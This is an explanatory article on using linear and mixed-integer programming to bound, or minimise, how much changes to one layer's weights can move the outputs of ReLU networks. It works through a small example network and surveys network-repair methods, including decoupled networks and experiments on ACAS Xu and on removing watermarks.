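# Bounding output change in piecewise-linear neural networks by linear programming

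## Piecewise-linear networks, linear regions and linear programs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each object the image might show. It does this through a long chain of simple arithmetic, using constants called weights, which are set by training on examples. Engineers often change the weights again after training, for instance to correct a mistake found in use, but a change aimed at one input can disturb the outputs for many others. For piecewise-linear networks, a large family whose functions consist of linear pieces, linear programming can compute how far a limited change in the weights can move an output. It can also find the smallest change that brings an output to a desired value. Both calculations are valid only under certain conditions, and most research in the field is about those conditions.

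### Units, patterns and regions

The units of a network are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, describe the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most common choice of fixed function. It is defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The unit is "on" when its output is positive and "off" when it is zero. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the whole network could compute only an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), because applying affine functions in sequence gives another affine function.

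A very small network is enough to show most of what matters. It has one input x, which runs from 0 to 2, two hidden units and one output:

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The example is adapted from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), which includes a third unit for x below zero. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is active, so N(x) = −x and N(0.5) = −0.5. Above 1 both units are active, so N(x) = −x + (x − 1) = −1 and N(1.5) = −1.

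An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off for that input. For x = 0.5 it is (on, off), and for x = 1.5 it is (on, on). Inputs that share a pattern make up a linear region, and this network has two, [0,1] and [1,2]. Both formulas give −1 at x = 1, where the intervals meet, so that point can be assigned to either region without changing the output.

The same thing happens in a network of any size. Hold the pattern fixed, and every ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. Put the weights of layer l into a matrix W_l and its biases into a vector b_l, and let D_l be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With two hidden layers the output is then

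W_3 D_2 (W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3

in which everything except x is constant. Multiplied out, it has the form Vx + a, an affine function. If the multiplication stops at an earlier layer, it gives the input to any hidden unit as an affine function of x, and the condition that this unit keeps its state is one linear inequality. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use this to write down the region around any input. It is the intersection of as many half-spaces as the network has hidden units, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single evaluation of the network at x supplies all of them.

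An intersection of finitely many half-spaces is a polyhedron, and a bounded polyhedron is a polytope. Some regions are unbounded, but real inputs usually lie in a box (pixel values between 0 and 1, say), and the part of each region inside the box is a polytope. A polytope can be described by its inequalities or by its corner points, called vertices. For example, the region [0,1] has the inequalities x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1 and the vertices 0 and 1. In higher dimensions the two lists can differ greatly in length. The box for images with 784 pixels has 1,568 inequalities but 2^784 vertices, a number with 237 digits.

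Each unit in the first hidden layer switches along a boundary that is flat across the whole input space. A deeper unit's boundary is flat only within each region formed by the earlier layers, and it bends between regions. Gaines and Bi (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that such a boundary can also cross itself or consist of separate pieces.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Their example network, with two inputs and six hidden units, has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition. Counting by activation pattern gives 7, because different patterns can produce the same affine function. This definition is still the useful one for weight changes, since the pattern determines which weights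 affect the output.

### The two effects of one weight

Suppose the weight from x to the second unit changes from 1 to 2. The unit now computes ReLU(2x − 1), so it switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, and from there on the network's output is −x + 2x − 1 = x − 1. Two things have happened at once. The slope on the right has gone from 0 to 1, and the boundary between the regions has moved from 1 to 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this double role "coupling", and they hold it responsible for the fact that repairing ordinary networks is computationally infeasible. (A decoupled network, their way out, keeps separate copies of the weights for the two roles.)

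At x = 1.5, the second unit stays on as the weight grows from 1 to 2, and the output rises steadily from −1 to 0.5. At x = 0.75, the unit is initially off, so the output stays at −0.75 until the weight reaches 4/3. The unit then switches on, and the output rises to −0.25 as the weight grows to 2. Calculating the output at x = 0.75 from the original activation pattern would give no change, whatever the new weight.

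Changing the weights that leave the last hidden layer does not move the region boundaries. In the example, doubling the coefficient of ReLU(x − 1) also raises the right-hand slope from 0 to 1, but the boundary stays at 1. More generally, if only one layer's weights change and no unit switches, the output is an affine function of those weights, so linear programming can be applied. The reason is the same as for the output being affine in x within a region.

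### Linear programs

A linear program (LP) maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities on its variables. For example, an LP might maximize 3u + 2v where u and v are at least 0, u is at most 3, and u + v is at most 4. The permitted points form a quadrilateral with corners (0,0), (3,0), (3,1) and (0,4). At these corners, 3u + 2v equals 0, 9, 11 and 8, so its maximum is 11, at u = 3 and v = 1.

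Checking the corners of a polytope is enough to bound a linear quantity on it. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of the corners, and the quantity at that point is the same weighted average of its corner values, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. The same is true of a network's output inside one of its linear regions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a method for proving that control systems are stable, uses this to verify that a network's output is positive throughout a region by checking only the corners. In the running example, N equals 0, −1 and −1 at the corners 0, 1 and 2, so the output stays between −1 and 0 on the whole interval.

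Some algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, and commercial software can solve very large LPs. Practical solvers do not list all the corners, which would be impractical in high dimensions.

Every LP also has a dual, which supplies proofs of bounds on the original objective. For example, doubling the inequality u + v ≤ 4 and adding u ≤ 3 proves that 3u + 2v ≤ 11, and anyone can check this using only the multipliers 2 and 1. The dual program searches for the best nonnegative multipliers, y and z. It minimises the upper bound 4y + 3z subject to y + z ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2, which ensure that y(u + v) + zu is at least 3u + 2v. Any pair that meets these constraints gives a valid bound. For instance, y = 3 and z = 0 give 12, which is correct but higher than necessary. The best pair gives the exact optimum, provided the original program has one. A solver that stops early on the dual of a maximisation still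 has a guaranteed upper bound, whereas one that stops early on the original problem has only a value that some point attains, and a higher value may exist.

Using an LP to find a small weight change requires a measure of size. Let Δ be the list of differences between the new weights and the trained ones. Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, |Δ1| + |Δ2| + …, and its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. Absolute values are not linear, but an LP can minimise either norm with extra variables. For the L1 norm, the LP has a variable t_i for each weight, with the constraint −t_i ≤ Δ_i ≤ t_i, and minimises the sum of the t_i. At the minimum, each t_i equals |Δ_i|. For the L-infinity norm, a single variable t replaces all the t_i.

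The smallest correction depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose a correction to two weights requires Δ1 + 2Δ2 ≥ 2. The smallest change in the L1 norm leaves the first weight alone and moves the second by 1, while the smallest in the L-infinity norm moves both by 2/3. Minimizing the L1 norm tends to concentrate the change in a few weights, whereas minimizing the L-infinity norm tends to spread it over many. A weight budget ε is usually a limit on the L-infinity norm, so no weight may move by more than ε, and it enters the linear program directly as −ε ≤ Δ_i ≤ ε.

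Norms also help measure the distance from a network input to the boundary where a unit switches. Croce and colleagues show that this distance is the absolute value of the unit's input divided by the norm of its slope. If the L-infinity norm measures the distance, the L1 norm measures the slope, and vice versa. At x = 0.5 in the example, the second unit receives −0.5 and its slope is 1, so the boundary is 0.5 away. The smallest such distance over all units is the distance to the edge of the region. In normally trained networks, Croce and colleagues found the regions too small for this distance to give a meaningful guarantee.

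### Counting the regions

A guarantee that covers infinitely many inputs, such as every brightness level of a picture, has to deal with every region those inputs pass through. The number of regions therefore decides what is feasible. With n hidden units there are 2^n conceivable activation patterns, and *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the use of that figure as an upper limit to work by Guido Montúfar and colleagues in 2014. Many of the patterns never occur. Three units on a plane draw three lines, and three lines cut a plane into at most 7 pieces, not 8. For one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, with d no larger than n, Huchette and colleagues give the maximum as

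C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. A layer of 100 units can thus produce 5,051 regions on two inputs and about 19 trillion on ten.

Adding layers multiplies the number of linear regions. In a construction by Montúfar's group, a layer of n units folds an interval into a zigzag with n linear pieces, and each later layer repeats the zigzag within every piece. L layers therefore produce n^L regions, which is more than a million for ten layers of four units. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) gives the maximum number of regions along a line as the product of (width + 1) over all the layers, or nearly ten million for the same forty units. Typical networks have far fewer. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) cites a result that the average number of regions along a line grows only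 in proportion to the number of units.

This is why low-dimensional sets of inputs are manageable. Sotoudeh and Thakur can list the regions quickly for a large network if the inputs lie along a line, and for a medium-sized one if they lie in a plane. Small networks allow more dimensions. A common method starts in one region and steps across its faces into the neighbours. Gaines and Bi proved that a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, however wide or deep the network is, so a typical region has few neighbours to check and the main obstacle is the number of regions. In November 2026 Yarbrough and colleagues listed 39,835 regions in 8 seconds for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. A network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units had 6.37 million regions, which took just under 16 minutes to list. Another with eight inputs and two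 layers of 64 units had only 734, so network size alone is a poor predictor of the number of regions. All of these networks are far smaller than an image classifier with hundreds of inputs.

Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every network unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

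Evaluating the network once at each input in a finite list identifies that input's region, so there is no need to count regions. For such a list, the subject reduces to two questions, which the small network can illustrate. If each weight may change by at most ε = 0.1, how far can N(1.5) move from −1? And if N(1.5) should have been −0.2, what is the smallest weight change that would produce that value?

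## How a linear program bounds the output change caused by a weight change

Both questions have exact answers as long as only one layer changes and no unit switches.

### An exact formula at one input

Take the network with two hidden layers and change only the second, replacing W_2 by W_2 + ΔW and b_2 by b_2 + Δb. The vector h that leaves the first hidden layer stays the same, since nothing before the second layer has changed. The units of the second layer therefore receive an extra ΔW h + Δb. If each of them keeps its on or off state, D_2 stays the same too, and the output changes by

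W_3 D_2 (ΔW h + Δb)

Write A for the constant matrix W_3 D_2. Raising the weight from unit j to unit i by some amount changes output k by A_ki h_j times that amount. For the bias of unit i the factor is A_ki. These factors are the entries of the weight Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's weights and biases at the input x. With all the changes collected in one list Δ, and f(x) for the old output, the new output is

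f(x) + JΔ

Here, the original output plus its derivative times the weight change Δ gives the new output exactly, until a unit switches. Such a formula is normally an approximation that gets worse as the step grows. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that it is exact for decoupled networks, where changing the value weights never switches a unit, so it holds there for a Δ of any size.

The weights can change in only one layer. If W_3 changed as well, the output would contain the product of the two changes, and a linear program cannot handle products of unknowns. The biases of later layers can also change, because only constants multiply them, and *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) lets all of them change along with one layer's weights.

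Now suppose that no weight may move by more than ε. The change in output k is a sum of terms J_ki Δ_i, and each term is largest when Δ_i equals ε with the same sign as J_ki. The largest possible change is therefore

ε × (|J_k1| + |J_k2| + …)

and the largest decrease is the same number with a minus sign. If every unit in the layer has a bias, the sum factors into the L1 norm of row k of A times (1 + the L1 norm of h). A computer gets h from one forward pass through the network and the row of A from one backward pass. If the budget instead limits the L1 norm of Δ, the worst case spends all of it on the weight with the largest entry, and the bound is ε times that entry.

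In the running example, let Δ2 and Δ3 be the changes to the weights from x into the first and second units, and Δ4 the change to the second unit's bias. (The numbering follows Sotoudeh and Thakur, whose Δ1 belongs to the omitted third unit.) At x = 1.5 both units are on, so the new output is

−1.5(1 + Δ2) + 1.5(1 + Δ3) − 1 + Δ4 = −1 − 1.5Δ2 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4

The row of J is (−1.5, 1.5, 1), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 4. With ε = 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.4 either way, so N(1.5) stays between −1.4 and −0.6.

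To answer the second question, we solve the same formula for ε. Raising N(1.5) from −1 to −0.2 requires a change of 0.8, and 4ε equals 0.8 when ε = 0.2, with Δ2 = −0.2 and Δ3 = Δ4 = 0.2. This is the smallest weight change in the L-infinity norm. In the L1 norm, the smallest is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, all of it on Δ2 or all on Δ3. In the Euclidean norm, it is 0.8 divided by the length of the row, or about 0.34.

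Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive a Euclidean formula of this kind for whole output vectors. They invert the later layers at the desired output to find how far the changed layer's result has to move. For a single input, the smallest weight change is that distance divided by the length of h. A longer h makes the layer more sensitive, because the same weight change can move its result further. The derivation assumes that the later layers are invertible near the relevant point. A ReLU that is off has no inverse, and for ReLU networks the formula may give only an upper bound on the smallest change. Evans and Tanner compare the formula with a cruder guarantee, which uses a single limit on how fast the outputs can change with any of the weights, and observe that the two are of the same order.

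These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the weights. Yi, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks*, start from the fact that multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged. If we do this to the second unit with the constant 10, the row of J at x = 1.5 becomes (−1.5, 0.15, 0.1), and the bound drops from 4ε to 1.75ε, although the two networks give the same output for every x. The bound for a budget of 0.1 per weight therefore depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights the network uses.

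### Where the linear program comes in

A linear program is useful when Δ must satisfy linear inequalities in addition to a box budget. A box budget alone does not require a solver. The program's objective is the quantity to bound, such as one entry of JΔ.

| Constraint | Form | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| One layer only | All other weights are constants | An output affine in Δ, with no products of unknowns |
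| Box budget | −ε ≤ Δ_i ≤ ε | A finite bound, with no weight moving far |
| L1 budget | −t_i ≤ Δ_i ≤ t_i, with the t_i adding up to at most ε | A limit on the total change, which may fall on a few weights |
| Sign constraints | Each unit's input stays ≥ 0 if it is on and ≤ 0 if it is off | A formula that is exact for the ordinary network |
| Output requirements | Limits on f(x) + JΔ at chosen inputs | The exclusion of weight changes that would spoil those outputs |

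The sign constraints are linear for the same reason the output is. Up to the first switch, the input to every unit in the changed layer and later layers is an affine function of Δ. Units in earlier layers cannot switch, so they need no constraint.

Output requirements can tighten a bound considerably. Suppose ε is 0.1 and N(0.5) may change by at most 0.02. At x = 0.5 only the first unit is on, so the output changes by −0.5Δ2, and the requirement limits Δ2 to between −0.04 and 0.04. N(1.5) can then change by at most 1.5 × 0.04 + 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.31, down from 0.4.

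For a classifier, the useful quantity is usually the gap between two scores, because the predicted class changes when another class's score exceeds the highest one. The linear program's objective should then be the difference between two rows of J. If the rows are (1, 2) and (1, 1), bounding the scores separately gives a bound of 3ε + 2ε = 5ε on how much the gap can shrink. But the difference of the rows is (0, 1), so the gap can change by at most ε, because the first weight changes both scores equally.

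The drawback of the linear program is its size, since each weight is a variable. A layer that connects 4,096 units to 4,096 others has nearly 17 million weights. The closed-form bound for the same layer still takes only the two passes.

### From one input to a whole region

To bound the output change over a whole linear region, it is enough to compute the bound at each vertex and keep the largest. In the example, the change throughout [1,2] is −xΔ2 + xΔ3 + Δ4, which multiplies x by the unknown weight changes. But for any particular Δ, the old and new outputs are both affine in x as long as the pattern holds, so their difference is too, and its extremes occur at vertices. The absolute values of the entries of J add up to 3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2, so with the pattern held fixed, the bound over the whole region is 5ε.

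If the set of inputs crosses several regions, each region contributes its own vertices. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that a vertex shared between regions must be counted once for each region. At x = 1, the pattern on the left gives a change of −Δ2 and the pattern on the right gives −Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4. If these differ, the output of a decoupled network jumps at x = 1.

The argument is cleanest for the output layer, whose weights do not affect any unit's state. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) contains a proof for this case, written for robot controllers. It bounds the sum of the absolute changes in all outputs, over a whole set of inputs, by the largest value at any vertex of

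the sum of |ΔW_ij| h_j(x) over all output weights, plus the sum of |Δb_i|

where h(x) is the vector that leaves the last hidden layer. For a specific weight change this can be too high, because it adds absolute values that might have cancelled. If the two output weights of the example change by 0.1 and −0.1, then N(2) changes by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, while the formula gives 0.3. For a box budget it is exact, since the budget also permits changes that all have the same sign. With ε on each of the two output weights, N moves by at most 3ε anywhere in [0,2], and no unit can switch.

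Finding the vertices takes the most computation, since it requires a list of the regions. Tao and colleagues observe that even for one region, no general polynomial-time method is known for turning a list of inequalities into a list of vertices. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, restate the bound and keep the lists short by combining many small networks instead of training one large one. The simulated controllers in the 2021 work had a single hidden layer of four units for each small cell of the robot's surroundings.

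A box budget can avoid this within a single region. The entries of h(x) are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, and their L1 norm is their sum, which is affine in x. Since A is constant in the region, the worst input maximises this sum, and one linear program over the region's inequalities finds it without listing any vertices. This method fails when output requirements must hold throughout the region, because the same Δ must then satisfy them at every vertex.

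### When units can switch

At x = 1.5, the second unit's input is 0.5 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4, which is at least 0.5 − 2.5ε. The unit therefore cannot switch off when ε is at most 0.2, and the bound of 4ε is exact for the ordinary network for these values of ε. At ε = 0.3, the bound gives a range of ±1.2, but the true range is −0.95 to 1.2 because the second unit's output cannot fall below zero.

That error is harmless because the formula overestimates the output change. At x = 0.75, the formula underestimates it. The second unit is off there, so the formula omits it and gives ±0.75ε, or ±0.225 at ε = 0.3. But the unit's input can rise from −0.25 to 0.275, which switches the unit on, and the output can increase by as much as 0.5. In a network with one hidden layer, only units that are off before the weight change can make the formula's result too small. With more layers, any unit that switches on or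 off can also alter the effect of units in later layers, and the error can have either sign.

Sign constraints do not solve this problem. They restrict the linear program to weight changes that keep the pattern, so any Δ it finds has exactly the predicted effect on the ordinary network. Someone looking for a correction needs that guarantee, although Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints are stricter than necessary. For someone who wants an upper limit on the damage, the constraints are unsuitable because they exclude changes that alter the pattern, which might do the most damage. The maximum at x = 0.75 is still 0.225 with the sign constraints.

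The simplest remedy is to shrink the budget ε. For each unit in the changed layer or after it, we divide the absolute value of its input by the sum of the absolute derivatives of that input with respect to the changing weights. No unit switches while ε is below the smallest of these ratios. If the weights move gradually from their old to their new values, the affine formulas are exact until the first switch, and under those formulas no unit's input reaches zero, so no switch occurs. The ratio for the second unit is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 at x = 1.5 and 0.25/1.75, about 0.14, at x = 0.75.

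The drawback is that the unit closest to switching sets the limit for the whole network, so the budget may be too small to be useful. If an input lies on a boundary that depends on the changing weights, the limit is zero. At x = 1, for example, the second unit receives exactly 0, so any positive budget can switch it either way. This method therefore cannot give a guarantee for all of [1, 2], but leaving out a margin near x = 1 helps. On [1.2, 2], the second unit stays on for any ε up to 1/11.

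Near such a boundary the vertex argument fails too. Set Δ3 = 0.1 and Δ4 = −0.2, and the second unit computes ReLU(1.1x − 1.2). The ordinary network's output is unchanged at both vertices, x = 1 and x = 2. In between, at x = 12/11, it has fallen by about 0.09, because the boundary has moved into the region. (The figure of 5ε still holds on [1,2], but only because this network has one hidden layer and both its units start on.)

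Another option is a bound that does not depend on the pattern. When a ReLU unit's input changes by some amount, its output changes by no more than that amount. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), which studies the hardness of exact bounds, uses this fact to limit the effect of weight changes even where a unit's input is exactly zero. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) applies it through the later layers. Its bound for one changed layer multiplies ε by the L1 norm of that layer's input and then, for each later layer, by the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. If the bias counts as a weight on a constant input of 1, the example has an input norm of x + 1 and output weights whose absolute values add up to 2. The results for ε = 0.3 are as follows.

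| Change in the output | x = 1.5 | x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pattern formula | −1.2 to 1.2 | −0.225 to 0.225 |
| Ordinary network, true range | −0.95 to 1.2 | −0.225 to 0.5 |
| Bound valid for any pattern | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.05 to 1.05 |

The bound in the last row always holds, but at x = 0.75 it is about twice the largest possible change, and each additional layer multiplies it by another worst-case factor.

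### Exact answers with on/off variables

Finding the true range requires considering every pattern that the budget allows. At x = 1.5 and ε = 0.3 there are two, since the first unit cannot switch. A linear program for the pattern (on, on), with its sign constraints, gives a change between −0.95 and 1.2. With the second unit off, the output is −1.5(1 + Δ2), and a second program gives a change between −0.95 and −0.05. Together they cover the true range. *ReLU activated Multi-Layer Neural Networks trained with Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2020) describes the same method for choosing weights in training, which is to fix the sign of each unit's input, solve the resulting linear programs and keep the best answer. With k units that can switch, there can be 2^k programs, or about a million for twenty units.

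Mixed-integer programming puts all the patterns into one problem by adding variables that may only be 0 or 1. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, use one such variable, φ, for each unit at each input. If z is the unit's input, known to lie between L and U, and y is its output, the ReLU becomes four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − L(1 − φ), y ≤ Uφ

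When φ = 1, the second and third constraints force y = z. When φ = 0, the first and fourth force y = 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. The limits L and U come from the weight budget by interval arithmetic, which sets each weight to the worst end of its permitted interval and passes the resulting ranges from layer to layer. For the second unit at x = 1.5 and ε = 0.3, L = −0.25 and U = 1.25. The first unit's input stays between 1.05 and 1.95, so that unit needs no φ. Tighter limits determine in advance whether more units are active, and they make the solver faster.

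Integer programs are NP-hard in general, as *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) notes, but letting φ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem back into a linear program. This relaxation allows every solution of the original problem and more, so the range it gives contains the true range but may be wider. For example, when x = 0.75 and ε = 0.3, the second unit's limits are −0.775 and 0.275. If the unit's weights do not change, z = −0.25 and its true output is 0, but φ = 0.5 allows an output of 0.1375. Later layers can magnify this error.

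The number of on/off variables grows with the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers from the changed layer onward. In *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) needed none to change the output layer, and the solver took longer when they changed earlier layers. In the 2023 work, the group adjusted a controller for a prosthetic ankle with three hidden layers of 32 units, using 150 recorded inputs. Changing the last hidden layer of that network involves up to 4,800 on/off variables. The solver took between two and eight minutes on average for three kinds of safety limit, and up to ten hours in other experiments with layers of up to 256 units. These programs also minimised the error on the training data, so computing only a bound on the output might take more or less time.

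The encoding also needs each input to be a known number, because an unknown x would multiply the unknown weights. So the guarantee of Majd and colleagues covers only the inputs on the list. To extend it to a continuous set, they propose alternating the program with a separate verifier, which searches the set for remaining violations and adds them to the list. If the verifier eventually finds none, the whole set is safe, but the process is not guaranteed to end.

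## 2019 to 2021: finding the smallest weight change, from exhaustive search to a linear program

Engineers correcting a trained network usually want to change it as little as possible. In 2019 and 2020, methods for doing this either changed one weight at a time or searched through activation patterns. In 2021 a linear program replaced both, but only for networks that keep two copies of their weights.

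### One weight at a time

ACAS Xu is a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One version uses neural networks with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur, in *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*, plotted the advisories of one such network over a two-dimensional slice of its inputs, with the speeds held constant. They found a stripe of positions behind the aircraft where the advisory was a turn towards the other aircraft. They set out to remove the stripe and two other oddities without retraining the network.

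Three things make this problem non-linear. Units switch as the weights change, so Sotoudeh and Thakur kept them from switching with a "frozen network", an earlier name for the decoupled network, in which one copy of the weights determines the activation pattern and only the other copy changes. The requirements cover infinitely many inputs, so they checked the vertices of the linear regions in the slice. Changes in different layers multiply each other, so they changed a single weight at a time.

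When only one weight is unknown, each requirement at each vertex becomes an interval of acceptable values for that weight. The best value lies in the most intervals, and a program can find it by sorting the endpoints and sweeping through them once. The method does this for every weight in a layer, makes the single most useful change, and starts again. This is a simple case of MAX-SMT, the problem of satisfying as many as possible of a list of logical and arithmetic conditions.

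Five such changes, in a network with about 13,000 weights, almost removed the stripe and raised the share of requirements met from 99.6% to 99.98%. Another repair, meant to make the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" symmetrical, raised the share from 88.5% to 97.0%. On a slice that the repair had not used, where both aircraft flew 50 km/h faster, the share rose from 88.9% to 95.6%, but a small patch of "strong right" appeared in an area that had been "weak left". None of the three repairs met all of its requirements, so the method gave no guarantee.

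Sotoudeh and Thakur already knew that changing a whole layer of a frozen network gives linear constraints in many variables. They passed these to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, and found it very slow, probably partly because they wanted to meet as many constraints as possible. For that goal, a solver must choose which constraints to give up, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially, whereas meeting all of them only requires solving a linear program.

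### Weight changes as the inputs of a verifier

A verifier normally holds a network's weights constant and searches a set of inputs for violations of a rule. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead held the input constant and treated the weight changes as the unknowns.

Their example has two inputs, two hidden units and two output scores. For the input (3, 4), the hidden units receive −5 and 2, so only the second is on, and the scores are −2 and 2. Suppose the first score should be at least as high as the second, and only the four weights into the hidden units may change, by amounts w1 to w4. The hidden units then compute

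ReLU(3w1 + 4w3 − 5) and ReLU(3w2 + 4w4 + 2)

This is itself a ReLU network, with w1 to w4 as its inputs, the numbers 3 and 4 as its weights, and −5 and 2 as its biases. A verifier can therefore determine whether any weight change with entries between −δ and δ has the desired effect, and return one if it exists. A binary search over δ then finds the smallest change to within any tolerance. In this example, the smallest δ is 2/7, or about 0.29. Setting w2 and w4 to −2/7 brings the second unit to zero and ties the two scores at 0.

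The method allows changes in only one layer, again to avoid products of unknowns. To handle several inputs, the verifier needs one copy of the constructed network per input, all with the same w1 to w4, and each copy adds on/off units. Verification is NP-complete, and verifiers' running time can grow exponentially with the number of these units.

Changing the output layer avoids the search, because no unit comes after it. In the example, the hidden units still output 0 and 2. If the weights from the second unit to the two scores change by u1 and u2, the scores become 2(−1 + u1) and 2(1 + u2). Finding the smallest change in the L-infinity norm is then a linear program: minimise M, subject to −M ≤ u1 ≤ M, −M ≤ u2 ≤ M and 2(−1 + u1) ≥ 2(1 + u2). The solution is M = 1, with u1 = 1 and u2 = −1. This is three and a half times the change needed in the hidden layer, so the layer where the smallest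 change is easiest to compute is not always the layer where that change is smallest.

A linear program can minimize the L1 norm of the weight change with one extra variable per weight, as described in the first section. Goldberger and colleagues believed that the absolute values ruled this out, and they used a slower verifier.

They tested the method on watermarks, which are secret inputs that a network's owner trains it to mislabel to prove ownership later. Their network for handwritten digits had one hidden layer of 150 units and 100 watermarks. For each watermark, they computed the smallest change to the 1,500 output weights that would alter its label, then measured the changed network's accuracy on ordinary digits, which was originally 97%.

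| Norm minimised | Size of the smallest change | Average accuracy afterwards | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.30 to 0.38 | 87% | 86% to 88% |
| L1 | 21.6 to 35.9 | 94% | 56% to 97% |

Every change described here was the smallest possible in its norm. The L1 changes reduced accuracy less on average than the L-infinity changes, but the worst of them reduced it by 41 percentage points. In one case that Goldberger and colleagues plotted, the L1 solution changed a single weight by about 35, while the L-infinity solution changed almost all 1,500 weights by about 0.3. Removing all 100 watermarks at once required changing weights by up to 2.18, and accuracy fell to 5%, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

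They also tried to make an ACAS Xu network obey a rule on a continuous set of inputs. They alternated between making a minimal change to the output layer and running a verifier to search for violations, an approach Majd and colleagues later proposed. Each of the three rounds changed one or two weights by a few thousandths. After several days the verifier was still checking the third version of the network, and they stopped it.

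### Two copies of the weights

Changing the output layer is easy because doing so cannot switch any unit. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur extended this property to every layer. They reused the frozen network, which they renamed the decoupled network, and allowed a whole layer to change instead of a single weight.

A decoupled network has two channels with the same structure. The activation channel contains the original weights. It processes the input first, and the program records which of its units are on. The value channel then processes the same input with its own weights. Each of its units passes its input through unchanged if the corresponding unit in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero if that unit is off. The result of the value channel is the network's output. With two hidden layers, and leaving out the biases, it is

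V_3 D_2 V_2 D_1 V_1 x

where V_1, V_2 and V_3 are the value weights, and the on/off matrices D_1 and D_2 depend only on x and the activation weights. Before a repair, the two channels have identical weights, and the decoupled network computes exactly the same function as the original.

Suppose V_2 changes by Δ. The activation channel does not contain V_2, so D_1 and D_2 stay the same, and the formula f(x) + JΔ is exact for any Δ. The sign constraints of the previous section are unnecessary because a value unit's own sign does not affect whether it is on.

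Changing the value weights also leaves the linear regions in place, because their boundaries depend only on the activation weights. Within each region, D_1 and D_2 are constant, so the output is still affine in x. In the running example, raising the second unit's weight on x from 1 to 2 moves the boundary from 1 to 0.5 in an ordinary network. In a decoupled network, the same change to the value weight leaves the boundary at 1. The output is still −x to the left of the boundary but becomes x − 1 to the right, so it jumps from −1 to 0 at the boundary.

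Because value units can also pass on negative numbers, the smallest repair of a decoupled network may be smaller than any repair of the ordinary network it came from. In Goldberger and colleagues' example, suppose the first score must be strictly higher than the second. In the ordinary network, lowering the second hidden unit can only produce a tie, so the first unit must switch on, and some weight must change by more than 5/7. In the decoupled network, the second unit can go slightly below zero, so any budget above 2/7 is enough.

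For smooth activation functions such as tanh, each value unit uses the tangent to the function at the corresponding activation unit's input. The output is again linear in one layer's value weights, so the method for individual inputs also works for networks that are not piecewise linear.

### Repairing a list of inputs

The algorithm for a finite list of inputs takes the network, the layer to change, and a set of linear inequalities that the output must satisfy at each input. It has four steps.

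1. Copy the network's weights into both channels.
2. For each input x, compute the output f(x) and the weight Jacobian J of the chosen value layer, and replace the output in each inequality by f(x) + JΔ.
3. Solve the linear program that minimises the L1 or L-infinity norm of Δ subject to all these inequalities.
4. Add Δ to the value weights of the chosen layer or, if the program has no solution, report that no repair of this layer exists.

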